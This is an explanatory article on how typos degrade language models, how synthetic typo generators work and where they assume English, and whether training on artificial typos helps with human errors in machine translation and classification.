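# Training Language Models on Synthetic Typos: Gains in Robustness and the Reach of English Error Models

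## Why do typos confuse language models, and what does training on typos mean?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict words or sort text into categories. People type most of what they give it, and typed text contains errors, but benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, contain very few. When researchers add errors to a benchmark, scores fall, even for recent models. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models on several kinds of task in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* and found losses throughout. The Qwen models they tested, for instance, scored over 50 on a reading-comprehension test with clean text and around 45 with one typo for every ten words.

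The usual remedy is to train the model on text with artificial typos added. Most programs that generate these typos assume English and an English keyboard. To use the remedy more widely, we need to know whether artificial typos prepare a model for the ones people make, and whether training on English typos helps in other languages.

### Typos, misspellings and noise

A typo (typographical error) is a slip made in typing a word the writer knows how to spell. A misspelling arises because the writer does not know the spelling or misremembers it, as with "definately". *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), reports that linguists similarly distinguish mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness, from errors, which come from a lack of knowledge. The survey uses "misspelling" for typos as well, and much of the literature is equally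 imprecise. "Noise" is broader and covers any departure of the input from the clean text of a benchmark.

Almost every typo is one of four edits, or a combination of them. Zhao and colleagues illustrate them on the sentence "Colorless green ideas smell furiously":

- Replacement: another character, usually from a neighbouring key, takes the place of the right one ("ideas" becomes "ideaa").
- Insertion: the finger catches an extra key ("green" becomes "greenm").
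- Deletion: a keystroke goes missing ("Colorless" becomes "Coorless").
- Transposition: two adjacent characters change places, often because the two hands fall out of step ("furiously" becomes "furioulsy").

Natural noise consists of errors that people made, while synthetic noise consists of errors that a program inserts into clean text. The program follows an error model, a set of rules or probabilities for which errors to insert and where. Some noise combines the two. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to test translation systems on natural noise but had no translated texts that contained any. They collected real errors from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' writing, then substituted them for the correct words in clean sentences. Sperduti and Moreo class this as "hybrid" because a person made each error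 but a program decided where it went.

### What a tokenizer does to a misspelt word

Before most language models process text, a subword tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which it has learned from a sample of text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the common methods. Byte-pair encoding, for example, repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as a single piece and rare ones as several. Each piece has a number that corresponds to a vector, a list of values that the model adjusted during training. The model receives only this vector, not the letters in the piece.

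Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, worked through what happens next in BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that dominated research for several years. Its tokenizer, WordPiece, always takes the longest piece that matches the start of what remains. Given "human nature", it finds "nature" in the vocabulary and passes on one piece. Suppose the writer types "natuee" instead:

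1. The tokenizer looks for "natuee" and does not find it.
2. It tries shorter and shorter beginnings until one matches, which is "nat".
3. It does the same with the remaining letters, "uee", and gets "##ue" and then "##e". (The two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.)
4. The model receives three vectors, for "nat", "##ue" and "##e".

The vector for "nature" reflects every sentence in the training text that contained the word. The vectors for the three pieces that replace it when it is misspelt "natuee" do not. "Nat" is a word in its own right, for a supporter of political independence, and the other two pieces appear in many unrelated words. The split causes trouble because none of the pieces has much to do with nature. Splitting is not harmful in itself. BERT's tokenizer also divides the correctly spelt "communicates" into "communicate" and "##s", and those pieces add up to roughly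 the right meaning.

Newer tokenizers have larger vocabularies and behave in much the same way. Altıntaş and colleagues ran "doctor" and "doctro" through several of them:

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | doctor | doc + ##tro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |

If the tokenizer learned its vocabulary from unedited web pages, a very common typo such as "teh" may be kept whole as a single token, and the model can learn its meaning as it would any other word's. Other typos leave most of the word intact. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, note that "robustnesss" still begins with "robust" and "##ness", whereas "inspird", for "inspire", is split into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd". In their tests, inserted characters hurt performance least and wrong keys hurt it most.

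A single wrong letter can change more of a model's input tokens than a missing word does. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this across five tokenizer families. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word altered 1.0 to 1.7. Altering more tokens doesn't necessarily lose more meaning, though. For the same number of altered tokens, deleting a word shifted the model's representation of the sentence about three times as far as changing a character did.

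Models can also use context to make up for part of the damage. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word. They kept only the definitions that a model got right, then inserted a stray letter or digit into the most important token, turning "young" into "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg". The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, still answered 86% correctly, and the largest, with 27 billion, answered 95%. The researchers also looked for the "neurons", individual units inside the network, that responded most to typos. Switching off the top 0.5% of them in the smallest model cut accuracy by 13 points on misspelt definitions and by 16 on clean ones. These units therefore do more than repair typos, and they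 seem to be part of how the model normally puts words together from pieces.

### Why reading letter by letter is not a cure

Typos also confuse models that work directly on characters, so the tokenizer is not the only cause. Belinkov and Bisk showed this in 2017 with a fully character-based translation system. They measured translation quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. The system scored 29.97 on clean German, 12.68 when about 40% of the words had natural errors, and 2.96 when every word had one keyboard typo.

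Belinkov and Bisk's explanation is that character-based translation models learn patterns of adjacent characters. One model they tested slides filters six characters wide along each word, so one wrong letter can spoil up to six overlapping windows. The filters were trained on clean text and have no pattern for the spoiled windows. Belinkov and Bisk also tried representing each word by the average of its character embeddings, which discards letter order. Scrambling a word's letters doesn't change that average, so the model still scored 27.53 BLEU on scrambled German text. A keyboard typo does change the average because it introduces a new letter, and the score dropped to 3.34.

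People make far fewer typos than one per word, so these figures exaggerate the everyday problem. In a more recent and milder test, Tao and colleagues found that working on characters reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. They gave a character-level model and three subword models the same further training, then replaced a tenth of all characters at random. The character-level model kept 70% of its clean score on a sentence-similarity test, while the subword models kept 49 to 55%.

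### The "Achilles' heel" studies

The idea that BERT's tokenizer was to blame took hold in 2020. Kumar and colleagues, who were building a chat system to screen job applicants, replaced a growing share of characters with their keyboard neighbours and fine-tuned BERT on the result. Fine-tuning is further training of a ready-made model on labelled examples of one task. With 10% of characters replaced, BERT's score fell from 0.93 to 0.62 at telling positive from negative film reviews, and from 0.89 to 0.65 on sentence similarity. They attributed the losses to BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, based on examples like "natuee". Sun and colleagues independently suggested the same cause around the same time.

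The following year, Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021) applied the recipe to six models of the period in *Noisy Text Data*, a sequel with the same main title. All six lost accuracy, though RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, usually lost the least. The sequel did not examine the tokenizers or explain RoBERTa's advantage. Its results also make the most dramatic of the earlier numbers hard to trust, because on the same film reviews, with the same 10% noise, BERT fell only from 0.938 to 0.882. The earlier sentence-similarity result held up, at 0.624.

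The evidence against the tokenizer was also weaker than the title suggests. Kumar and colleagues tried two other tokenizers, and both did worse, but the BERT model they used had never been trained with either, so it received most misspelt words as an "unknown" symbol. A fair test requires models that differ only in the tokenizer they were trained with. Altıntaş and colleagues later built 14 such models. On English questions with typos, scanning errors and missing spaces, the models lost between 10% and 19% of their accuracy, depending on the tokenizer. So the tokenizer matters, but none of those tested eliminated the loss, and the most robust model was also the least accurate on clean English.

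### Training on typos

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of training examples to the training data while keeping their labels. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, applied it to requests like those people make to a booking assistant. Their models perform two tasks at once. Intent classification assigns the whole request to one category, such as asking for a flight. Slot labelling marks the words that give each piece of information, such as the departure city.

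One of their example sentences shows the procedure:

- Clean copy: "book a flight from San Jose to NYC". The intent is a flight request, "San Jose" is the departure city, "NYC" is the destination, and every other word has the label "outside any slot".
- Noised copy: "book a flite from San Jose to NYC". All the labels stay as they were.
- Training step: the model predicts labels for both copies. The training program measures how far each prediction is from the correct labels and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error.

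Because both copies have the same labels, the adjustment moves the model towards treating the fragments of "flite" in that position as it treats "flight". The method is inexpensive because nobody has to label new data. Sperduti and Moreo describe three limits: training takes longer, the program will produce some errors far more often than people do, and there are too many possible misspellings to cover.

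Developers can add the errors at two points. Task-time augmentation, as in the example, alters the labelled data for a particular task. Pre-training augmentation alters the unlabelled text from which a model learns language in general. Sengupta and colleagues tried both. For the pre-training version, they trained BERT for another 9,500 steps to predict hidden words, as in its original training, on text from books and Wikipedia with synthetic misspellings at a rate of 5%. In principle, developers need to do this only once for all later tasks, whereas they must repeat task-time augmentation for each one.

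The effect of typos also depends on how the program chooses them. Random typos can fall anywhere, while adversarial typos are found by searching for errors that make a particular model fail. Sun and colleagues calculated which word in a sentence from a film review most influenced BERT's classification, tried various typos in that word, and kept the most harmful one. One such typo cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%. One typo in a randomly chosen word cut it to 86.1%, and one in the least influential word cut it to 91.7%. The 86.1% figure probably still overstates the effect of purely random typos. Ten typos in random words cut accuracy to 39.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the program was still choosing among typos after picking a word at random. Adversarial results describe a worst case, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will run into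 trouble.

### Measuring the loss

The robustness gap is a model's score on clean test data minus its score on the same data with noise. Sengupta and colleagues report the numbers for BERT trained without augmentation and tested on requests in which 15% of the words had misspellings from a public collection of human errors. ATIS contains questions about air travel, and SNIPS contains commands to a voice assistant. The score for slots is F1, which combines the share of marked slots that are correct with the share of true slots that the model finds.

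| Test set and task | Clean | Misspelt | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, intent (accuracy) | 98.8 | 97.3 | 1.5 |
| ATIS, slots (F1) | 95.6 | 86.5 | 9.1 |
| SNIPS, intent (accuracy) | 99.0 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| SNIPS, slots (F1) | 96.3 | 91.2 | 5.1 |

The film-review scores of Kumar and colleagues do not measure a gap in this sense, because the researchers added noise to the training data as well as the test data. A fall in the score therefore combines the effects of worse training data and a harder test.

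Typos lower slot-labelling scores several times as much as intent-classification scores on the same sentences. An average ATIS request has about 11 words, so at an error rate of 15%, one or two of them contain a typo. The intent usually survives because the remaining words still show that someone is asking about a flight. In slot labelling, however, the model must label every word, including the misspelt one, and no other word can replace it. Sengupta and colleagues found that "nite" for "night" often made the model miss the time of day, while "suntday" for "sunday" was less of a problem. Yet most of the errors fell outside the slots, in the connecting words. Those words also distinguish a departure city from a destination, so an error in one of them may well cause the model to mislabel a correctly spelt word next to it.

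Other tasks that depend on particular words are fragile too. When Sun and colleagues put a single typo into a random word of a question, BERT's F1 score for finding the answer in a passage fell from 88.2 to 60.5. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar contrast in newer models, whose performance held up fairly well when deciding whether one sentence follows from another but not when solving school mathematics problems.

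The slot and intent figures come from models trained and tested in English. Multilingual models also allow zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, in which developers fine-tune a model on labelled task data in one language and test it in others for which it had no labelled examples. If the English fine-tuning data include artificial typos, the model trains on English errors but is tested on errors in a language that may have different letters, a different keyboard and different kinds of typo. Much of the benefit could carry over if training on typos teaches the model to rely more on context when a typo splits a word into fragments. If the model instead becomes familiar with the particular fragments that English typos produce, there is little reason to expect the benefit to transfer.

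## How are artificial typos made, and where do the methods assume English?

The word fragments a model is trained on depend on how the typos are made. Programs make typos in five main ways: they edit characters at random, replace a letter with a neighbouring key, draw edits from probabilities measured on real errors, look up known misspellings, or search for the edit that harms a model's performance most. Each method needs some resource, such as a keyboard map or a list of misspellings, and the assumption of English usually comes from that resource.

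### Random edits

The simplest generators change characters without regard to how people type. nlpaug, a Python library for altering training text, works like this by default:

1. It selects about 30% of the words, passing over any with fewer than four characters.
2. In each selected word, it selects about 30% of the characters, and at least one.
3. At those places it makes whichever edit the user has chosen: inserting, replacing or deleting a character, or swapping it with a neighbour.
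4. For an insertion or a replacement, it draws the new character from a pool in which every character has the same chance.

The default pool of 74 characters contains the 26 lower-case and 26 capital letters of the English alphabet, ten digits and twelve symbols such as "%" and "&". Only about a third are lower-case letters, so most replacements look like "fli7ht" or "fliKht", which people seldom type. Users can restrict the pool to lower-case letters, which makes the errors look much more natural.

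Random insertions and substitutions require only an alphabet, and random deletions and swaps don't require one. The Python library nlpaug accepts any list of characters, so a single setting adapts it to Greek or Russian. If the user overlooks that setting, nlpaug will put Latin letters and percent signs in Greek words. Another library, textacy, can choose replacements according to how common each character is in a given language. If the user names no language, it defaults to unaccented Latin letters and digits.

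The alphabet also has to be fairly small. Chinese has thousands of characters, and a randomly drawn one will almost never be one that a person might type by mistake.

### Neighbouring keys

A generator needs a map of the keyboard to imitate slips onto a neighbouring key. *TextAttack* (2020) introduced a library for attacking language models and augmenting their training data. Its keyboard function contains a table of neighbours for the letters a to z on a QWERTY keyboard. The function picks a random position in a word and replaces the letter there with one of its neighbours, each with the same chance. A small mistake in the table lets "g" become "d", two keys away, but not "f", the key right beside it.

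The function has no replacement for a letter outside the table and leaves the word as it was, so Russian text comes out unchanged, without any warning. German text gets errors, but some are wrong for a German keyboard, which has "z" between "t" and "u" where an English one has "y". A German typist who misses "t" may well hit "z", a typo that TextAttack's table never produces.

A different keyboard map solves this problem, and some libraries provide one. nlpaug's keyboard function defaults to English but also has maps for Thai, Turkish, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Ukrainian and Hebrew, and users can add their own. TextFlint, a similar library, lists Thai as a built-in option, but its code stops with an error for every language except English unless the user supplies a layout. Even DaCy, a library made for Danish, has a character-replacement function that defaults to an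 English QWERTY keyboard, which has no keys for "æ", "ø" and "å".

Small choices in a keyboard map affect how many errors a text receives. *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a large collection of text-altering functions contributed by many researchers, includes "butter fingers", which makes keyboard typos. HELM, a suite of tests for language models, uses an adapted version. According to the suite's documentation page *Perturbations*, this version allows only directly adjacent keys, removes special characters such as commas, and avoids "replacing" a letter with itself. Before that last change, some of the typos would have left the text unchanged, so the true error rate must have been lower than the rate the user requested.

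### Probabilities measured on real errors

Keyboard maps don't show how often people hit a wrong key rather than leave out a letter. In *Spelling Correction of User Search Queries through Statistical Machine Translation*, Hasan, Heger and Mansour (2015) took these proportions from eBay searches. They looked for shoppers who typed two similar queries within 20 seconds, since the second was often a correction. Annotators checked a sample and supplied the right spelling. In 4,600 of these queries, about 6% of characters were wrong. Replacements made up 43% of the errors, insertions 33%, deletions 18% and transpositions 6%.

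To make artificial errors, the researchers took common queries that were almost certainly correct, such as "wedding dress", and gave each character a 6% chance of an edit. The program chose the type of each edit according to the measured shares. For a replacement or an insertion, it drew a distance on an English keyboard from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of one key, so it usually picked a neighbouring key or one close by. The results included "weddig dress" and "weddinb dreess". Ten passes over 688,000 queries produced 4.6 million distinct pairs of misspelt and correct queries.

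The 6% is much higher than the rate at which shoppers mistype. The researchers looked for queries that people went back to change, so about 84% of the sample contained an error. The shares of the four edits are probably more reliable than the 6%.

Sengupta and colleagues used this method to make the misspellings in their training data. They kept real misspellings for the test set because they thought collections of human errors don't generalise well to new languages or subjects. Hasan and colleagues' method only partly avoids this problem, because it uses an English keyboard and error proportions from English queries. The researchers removed queries that annotators had marked as being in other languages, about 8% of the sample.

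Shah and de Melo (2020), in *Correcting the Autocorrect*, estimated separate probabilities for every character. For replacements they calculated two numbers for each character c:

- P(replacement | c) = the number of times people replaced c ÷ the number of times c occurs
- P(c′ | c) = the number of times people typed c′ in place of c ÷ the number of times people replaced c

Suppose, with invented figures, that "e" occurs 10,000 times and people typed another letter instead 120 times, 48 of them "r". The chance that an "e" is replaced is then 1.2%, and the chance that the replacement is "r" is 40%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.48% chance that an "e" becomes "r". Deletions and transpositions have similar formulas. The researchers attributed each extra letter to whichever of its neighbours in the word had the key closer to it. They counted doubled letters separately, because nobody can tell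 which of the two is extra.

The program then goes through a clean text character by character. At each character, it considers the error types in random order and moves on to the next character once an error occurs.

Shah and de Melo took their counts from the Twitter Typo Corpus, 39,171 pairs of a mistyped English word and its correction. Every pair contains an error, so the corpus shows which typos are common but not what share of words people mistype. The researchers therefore set the overall rate themselves, at three levels. The table gives the resulting share of corrupted words in two collections of reviews.

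| Characters with an error | Corrupted words, Amazon food reviews | Corrupted words, IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| 7.5% | 28.7% | 27.3% |
| 15% | 48.3% | 42.1% |

An error rate per character puts errors in far more words than the same rate per word. At 5% per character, more than a fifth of five-letter words contain an error. Studies report both kinds of rate, and comparing them directly is misleading.

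Shah and de Melo added a final step to imitate bad autocorrection on phones. They passed each corrupted word to a spell checker and generally took its highest-ranked wrong suggestion. This replaces the typo with a real but incorrect word. A tokenizer doesn't break such a word into odd fragments, as it does "natuee", so only the context can reveal the mistake.

The two researchers ran their experiments in English but think the method would suit any language with a true alphabet. That seems right, provided the language has a spell checker and a large enough collection of errors with their corrections. The spelling toolkit SAGE includes a similar generator, *Augmentex*, which uses error statistics from KartaSlov, a Russian-language project.

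### One sentence, three generators

The table shows the differences on the flight request from the previous section, "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", with the chances at each step and one possible result.

| Generator | Chances | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| nlpaug, random replacement | About 2 of the 8 words; at least 1 character in each; every new character 1 in 74 | boLk a fli7ht from San Jose to NYC |
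| TextAttack, neighbouring key, applied to "flight" | Each letter 1 in 6; each listed neighbour of "g" 1 in 7 | book a flihht from San Jose to NYC |
| Hasan and colleagues, measured shares | Each letter: replacement 2.6%, insertion 2.0%, deletion 1.1%, transposition 0.4% | book a flighr frm San Jose to NYC |

Each percentage in the last row is the 6% error rate multiplied by that edit's share. The sentence has 27 letters, so this method makes 1.6 errors on average and leaves about one copy in five unchanged.

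When TextAttack makes a keyboard typo in "flight", it produces "flihht" once in 42 attempts. When nlpaug replaces one character at random, it produces "flihht" once in 444. A model trained on keyboard typos therefore sees the same few misspelt forms repeatedly, while random edits give it many more. A model that learns particular fragments should gain more from keyboard typos than from random edits if its users type on that keyboard, and less if they don't.

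None of the three is likely to produce "flite", because changing "flight" to "flite" takes three separate edits that make sense only to someone spelling by ear.

### Lists of common misspellings

A lookup generator replaces a word with one of the misspellings recorded for it in a list, which is how it can produce "flite". Words that are not on the list stay as they are. HELM has such a function, and its documentation gives the examples "Aready" for "Already" and "availible" for "available". In HELM's standard mix of alterations, each word on the list has a 10% chance of being misspelled.

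English has many such lists. Cultural Cartography's *english misspellings* combines several into 93,488 pairs. Its sources include Wikipedia, the spell checker GNU Aspell, the Birkbeck Spelling Error Corpus, and a 1964 book on teaching, *English for the Rejected*. Microsoft collected another list from keystroke records by looking for places where people went back and corrected themselves. *Typo/Spelling Error Dataset* (2022), a blog post about these resources, quotes "abay" for "away" and "acheve" for "achieve". It also points out that people correct only the errors they notice, so keystroke records will miss many misspellings by writers who thought they had the word right.

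Lookup depends on English more heavily than the other methods. The function in nlpaug loads an English list unless the user supplies another, but other lists are hard to find. The entries also reflect how English spells sounds. "Flite" is a natural mistake because English spells the same sound differently in "flight" and "kite", and so is "availible", because you can't tell from the sound of the unstressed vowel which letter to use. Translating the list would therefore be useless, and someone has to collect misspellings for each language. Lists of whole words also cover less of a language in which each word has dozens of endings, since a misspelling recorded for one form doesn't help with the rest.

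### Searching for the most harmful typo

TextAttack divides the search for an adversarial typo into four parts: a goal, such as changing the model's classification; constraints on how much the text may change; a transformation that generates candidate edits; and a search method that chooses among them. Any of the typo generators above can serve as the transformation.

Trying every edit is slow. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a shortcut for models that read individual characters, and *White-to-Black* (2019) sets out the calculation. The model receives each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character. The search then proceeds as follows:

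1. Run the model once on the text and compute the loss, a number for how wrong its answer is.
2. Run the calculation backwards once. This gives a slope for every slot at every position, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if the number in that slot increased.
3. Consider changing character a at position i to character b. The change takes 1 away from the slot for a and adds 1 to the slot for b, so the estimated rise in the loss is the slope for b at position i minus the slope for a at position i.
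4. Make the change with the largest estimated rise.

If the slope for "k" at some position is 0.9 and the slope for the present letter is 0.2, replacing that letter with "k" should raise the loss by about 0.7. The flight request has 34 characters including spaces, so an alphabet of 74 characters allows 2,482 single changes. HotFlip ranks them all after one forward and one backward run. The ranking is approximate because a slope is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a letter is a large one. To find several typos that work together, HotFlip keeps the best few combinations at each step and extends them, which requires further runs.

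HotFlip needs access to the model's gradients, and it doesn't transfer directly to subword models, where changing one letter can replace a word piece with several others. TextAttack's version of HotFlip therefore swaps whole words.

DeepWordBug needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on subword models. According to the description of TextAttack on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the attack first replaces each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the model's score changes. Starting with the top-ranked word, it tries inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or swapping two neighbouring letters, and keeps the most damaging edit. It continues down the ranking until the classification changes or it reaches a limit on edits. Sun and colleagues attacked BERT in much the same way. TextBugger, another well-known attack, also substitutes look-alike characters, such as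 the digit 0 for "o", and inserts spaces inside words.

HotFlip uses whatever characters the model can read, and DeepWordBug needs an alphabet and a way to divide the text into words. Neither needs a keyboard map or a list of misspellings, and little about them is specific to English. TextBugger's extra spaces, though, make sense only in a language that puts spaces between words.

### What the popular libraries support

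CheckList, a toolkit for testing how models behave, has a typo function that swaps two neighbouring characters and works on any text. TextAttack's recipe named after CheckList makes no typos and changes names, places, numbers and contractions instead.

| Library | Typo function | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| nlpaug | Random edits | Any alphabet the user supplies; English letters by default |
| nlpaug | Neighbouring key | Eleven languages, or any layout the user supplies; English by default |
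| nlpaug | Misspelling list | English; the user can supply another list |
| TextAttack | Random edits | No language setting; the user can specify the letters to insert |
| TextAttack | Neighbouring key | Letters a to z on a QWERTY keyboard |
| NL-Augmenter | Neighbouring key ("butter fingers") | QWERTY keyboard |
| NL-Augmenter | Similar-sounding characters | Chinese |
| CheckList | Swapped neighbours | Any |

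NL-Augmenter has 117 text-altering functions in all, and one contributor describes a further typo function that draws on collections of misspellings.

In these libraries, English is mostly a default that users can change if they know they need to. The clearest exception is TextAttack's keyboard function, which users cannot adapt without rewriting it. Defaults still influence what people build. For example, Data-Juicer, a toolkit for preparing training data, includes nlpaug's typo functions in a component meant only for English samples, although nlpaug's keyboard typos are available in ten other languages.

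### Tied to English, or only tried on it

Some of the English assumptions disappear when a user replaces one file, while others are part of the procedure itself.

| Assumption | Methods that make it | What another language needs |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY layout | Neighbouring keys; measured probabilities | A map of the local keyboard |
| Latin alphabet | Random edits with default settings | A list of the language's characters |
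| English misspellings and sound-to-spelling rules | Lookup | A new collection of human errors |
| Spaces between words | Lookup; any method that picks a word first | A program that divides text into words |
| One keystroke per character | Nearly all character edits | A model of how people enter the script |

Lookup works only for the language of its list. Random edits, neighbouring keys, measured probabilities and adversarial search can in principle be used for other languages, though researchers have tried them mostly on English. For example, the generator that Zhao and colleagues used for their multilingual tests starts from the keyboard of each language.

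Word spacing is a problem even in languages that a library officially supports. nlpaug has a Thai keyboard map, but it selects words before it selects letters, and Thai writers don't put spaces between words. So a user may have to add a word-splitting program, which nlpaug has a setting for.

The assumption of one keystroke per character is harder to remove. A Korean typist presses two or more keys to build one syllable block, so one wrong key changes part of a block, whereas a random edit replaces or deletes the whole block. Most people who type Chinese spell the sound of a word in Latin letters (pinyin) and choose the characters from a menu, so they can press every key correctly and still pick the wrong word.

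NL-Augmenter's Chinese function imitates this by replacing characters or words with others that have similar pinyin, and HELM includes a version of it. In HELM's example, the function changes a sentence meaning "I want to buy a new mobile phone" by replacing *shǒujī* (手机, "mobile phone") with *shōují* (收集, "collect"). Without the tone marks, both are "shouji", so the typist enters the same letters for either. The typist presses no wrong key, and both characters of the word change at once, so a generator that edits one character at a time would be very unlikely to produce this error, whatever keyboard map it had.

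## Does training on artificial typos help with the typos people make?

A typo generator is worth using only if training on its output also helps with errors that people made. Two studies of machine translation tested this in 2018 and 2019 and reached opposite conclusions. Both trained small models from scratch to translate TED talks into English from French, German and Czech, using 122,000 to 235,000 sentences per language. Large pre-trained models have since replaced such systems, so the scores are out of date, but the studies still matter because they compare different kinds of artificial error with human ones.

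### Belinkov and Bisk: almost no benefit

Belinkov and Bisk, whose study appeared at a conference in 2018, made four kinds of synthetic noise. They illustrate each on the word "noise":

- Swap: two neighbouring letters inside the word change places ("nosie").
- Middle scramble: every letter except the first and last moves at random ("nisoe").
- Full scramble: all the letters move at random ("iones").
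- Keyboard typo: a neighbouring key on the language's usual keyboard replaces one letter ("noide").

To create natural noise, the researchers replaced every word that had an entry in their lists of human errors. This changed about 40% of the words in the French and German test sets and half of those in the Czech one. The French list came from Wikipedia edits, most of which corrected accents, verb forms and words that sound alike, so the French test contains more misspellings than typing slips.

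They retrained the model with filters six characters wide, a character CNN (convolutional neural network). It represents each word by 1,000 numbers, the highest score that each of its 1,000 filters gives anywhere in the word. A recurrent network then reads the words one after another and produces the translation.

Belinkov and Bisk replaced the whole training set with a noisy copy, which they made once and used throughout training. For mixtures of noise, they picked one kind at random for each sentence. The table gives BLEU scores for French.

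| Noise in the training data | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.54 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Full scramble | 39.53 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Full scramble and keyboard typos | 39.23 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| All three | 36.97 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on keyboard typos almost eliminated the model's trouble with them but did not help with natural errors. Even the best mixture of artificial errors raised the score on natural errors by only 1.29 points. Training on natural errors didn't help with keyboard typos either. Sperduti and Moreo describe a similar experiment by Heigold and colleagues (2018), who trained models on text with scrambled, swapped or replaced letters and found that every model did noticeably worse on kinds of noise it had not been trained on.

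The score of 36.00 is inflated because the training and test errors came from the same list. French words on the list had an average of 2.7 recorded errors each, so the model had probably seen many of the test misspellings in training. The experiment doesn't show how well the model handles misspellings that aren't on the list.

The same model probably scored low on clean text (28.77) because the program replaced a listed word every time it occurred, so the training text hardly ever contained the correct spelling of many common words. Keyboard typos also affected every word, but in different places each time, so each part of a word stayed intact in most of its occurrences. When Belinkov and Bisk mixed natural errors with keyboard typos, the clean score rose to 38.47 and the natural-error score stayed high, at 34.66.

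### Karpukhin and colleagues: up to half the loss regained

A year later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a much better result from simpler typos. For each word in the training data, their program made a random draw:

- With a probability of 60%, the word stayed as it was.
- With a probability of 10% each, the program deleted a character, inserted one, replaced one with a random character or swapped two neighbours.

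The program never changed one-letter words. It drew new typos in each epoch, or pass through the training data, so the model saw the same sentence with different typos each time. At these rates, "book a flight from San Jose to NYC" would get about three typos per pass.

The researchers used human errors only for testing. They argued that such errors take a lot of work to collect, and that people from different backgrounds and periods make different errors. They took the test errors from largely the same collections as Belinkov and Bisk and inserted them into clean sentences in the same way.

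To compare languages, we can calculate how much of the damage the training undid:

share regained = (noisy score after typo training − noisy score after clean training) ÷ (clean score after clean training − noisy score after clean training)

For German, the model trained on clean text scored 34.20 on clean sentences and 12.49 on sentences with as many natural errors as the list allowed, a loss of 21.71 points. The model trained on typos scored 23.34 on the same noisy sentences, regaining 10.85 points, or half of the loss.

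| Source language | Test words with an error | BLEU lost | BLEU regained | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39% | 21.71 | 10.85 | 50% |
| French | 54% | 28.13 | 7.95 | 28% |
| Czech | 25% | 10.84 | 2.27 | 21% |

These are large gains, but hardly anyone writes text with an error in every second or third word. Karpukhin and colleagues also tested lower rates. The next table shows how many points typo training added or took away, with the share of words containing an error in brackets.

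| Source language | No errors | Few | More | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −0.67 | +0.22 (2.4%) | +3.39 (9.7%) | +10.85 (39%) |
| French | +0.33 | +1.15 (3.3%) | +3.59 (13.5%) | +7.95 (54%) |
| Czech | −0.39 | −0.12 (1.6%) | +0.60 (6.1%) | +2.27 (25%) |

With errors in 2 or 3% of words, the gain is about one point in French and close to zero in German and Czech. Differences of less than a point may be due to chance, because scores on clean text moved by up to 0.67 in either direction. There was also little to regain, since the German model trained on clean text lost only 1.47 points at the lowest error rate.

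An average over a whole test set doesn't show what happens to individual sentences. The German test sentences have about 19 words each, so at an error rate of 2.4%, roughly six in ten contain no error and can't benefit. The gain for the others must be larger than the average suggests. A user who has mistyped an important word cares about that sentence rather than the average.

### Why the results differed

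German allows the closest comparison between the two studies. Natural errors affected about 40% of the test words in both, and the models trained on clean text had similar scores on them, 14.02 and 12.49. The French and Czech test sets differed more in how many words contained errors. Applying the same formula to Belinkov and Bisk's best-known artificial mixture gives these shares:

| Source language | Full scramble and keyboard typos (Belinkov and Bisk) | Four random edits (Karpukhin and colleagues) |
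|---|---|---|
| German | 8% | 50% |
| French | 5% | 28% |
| Czech | −9% | 21% |

Karpukhin and colleagues looked for the cause with an ablation. They trained German models on each edit alone, at a rate of 10%, and then on the full mixture with one edit left out. On the test set with the most natural errors, training on clean text gave a score of 12.49, and training on the full mixture gave 23.34.

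| Edit | Trained on this edit alone | Trained on the mixture without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion matters most by either measure, and insertion comes second. Belinkov and Bisk used neither. All four of their synthetic noises keep a word's length the same, but people often leave letters out, as in about a third of the German errors they examined by hand. Without deletion, the later mixture gained 2.47 points over clean training, not much more than the 1.57 that Belinkov and Bisk's mixture gained in German. The two studies therefore agree fairly well when they use similar edits.

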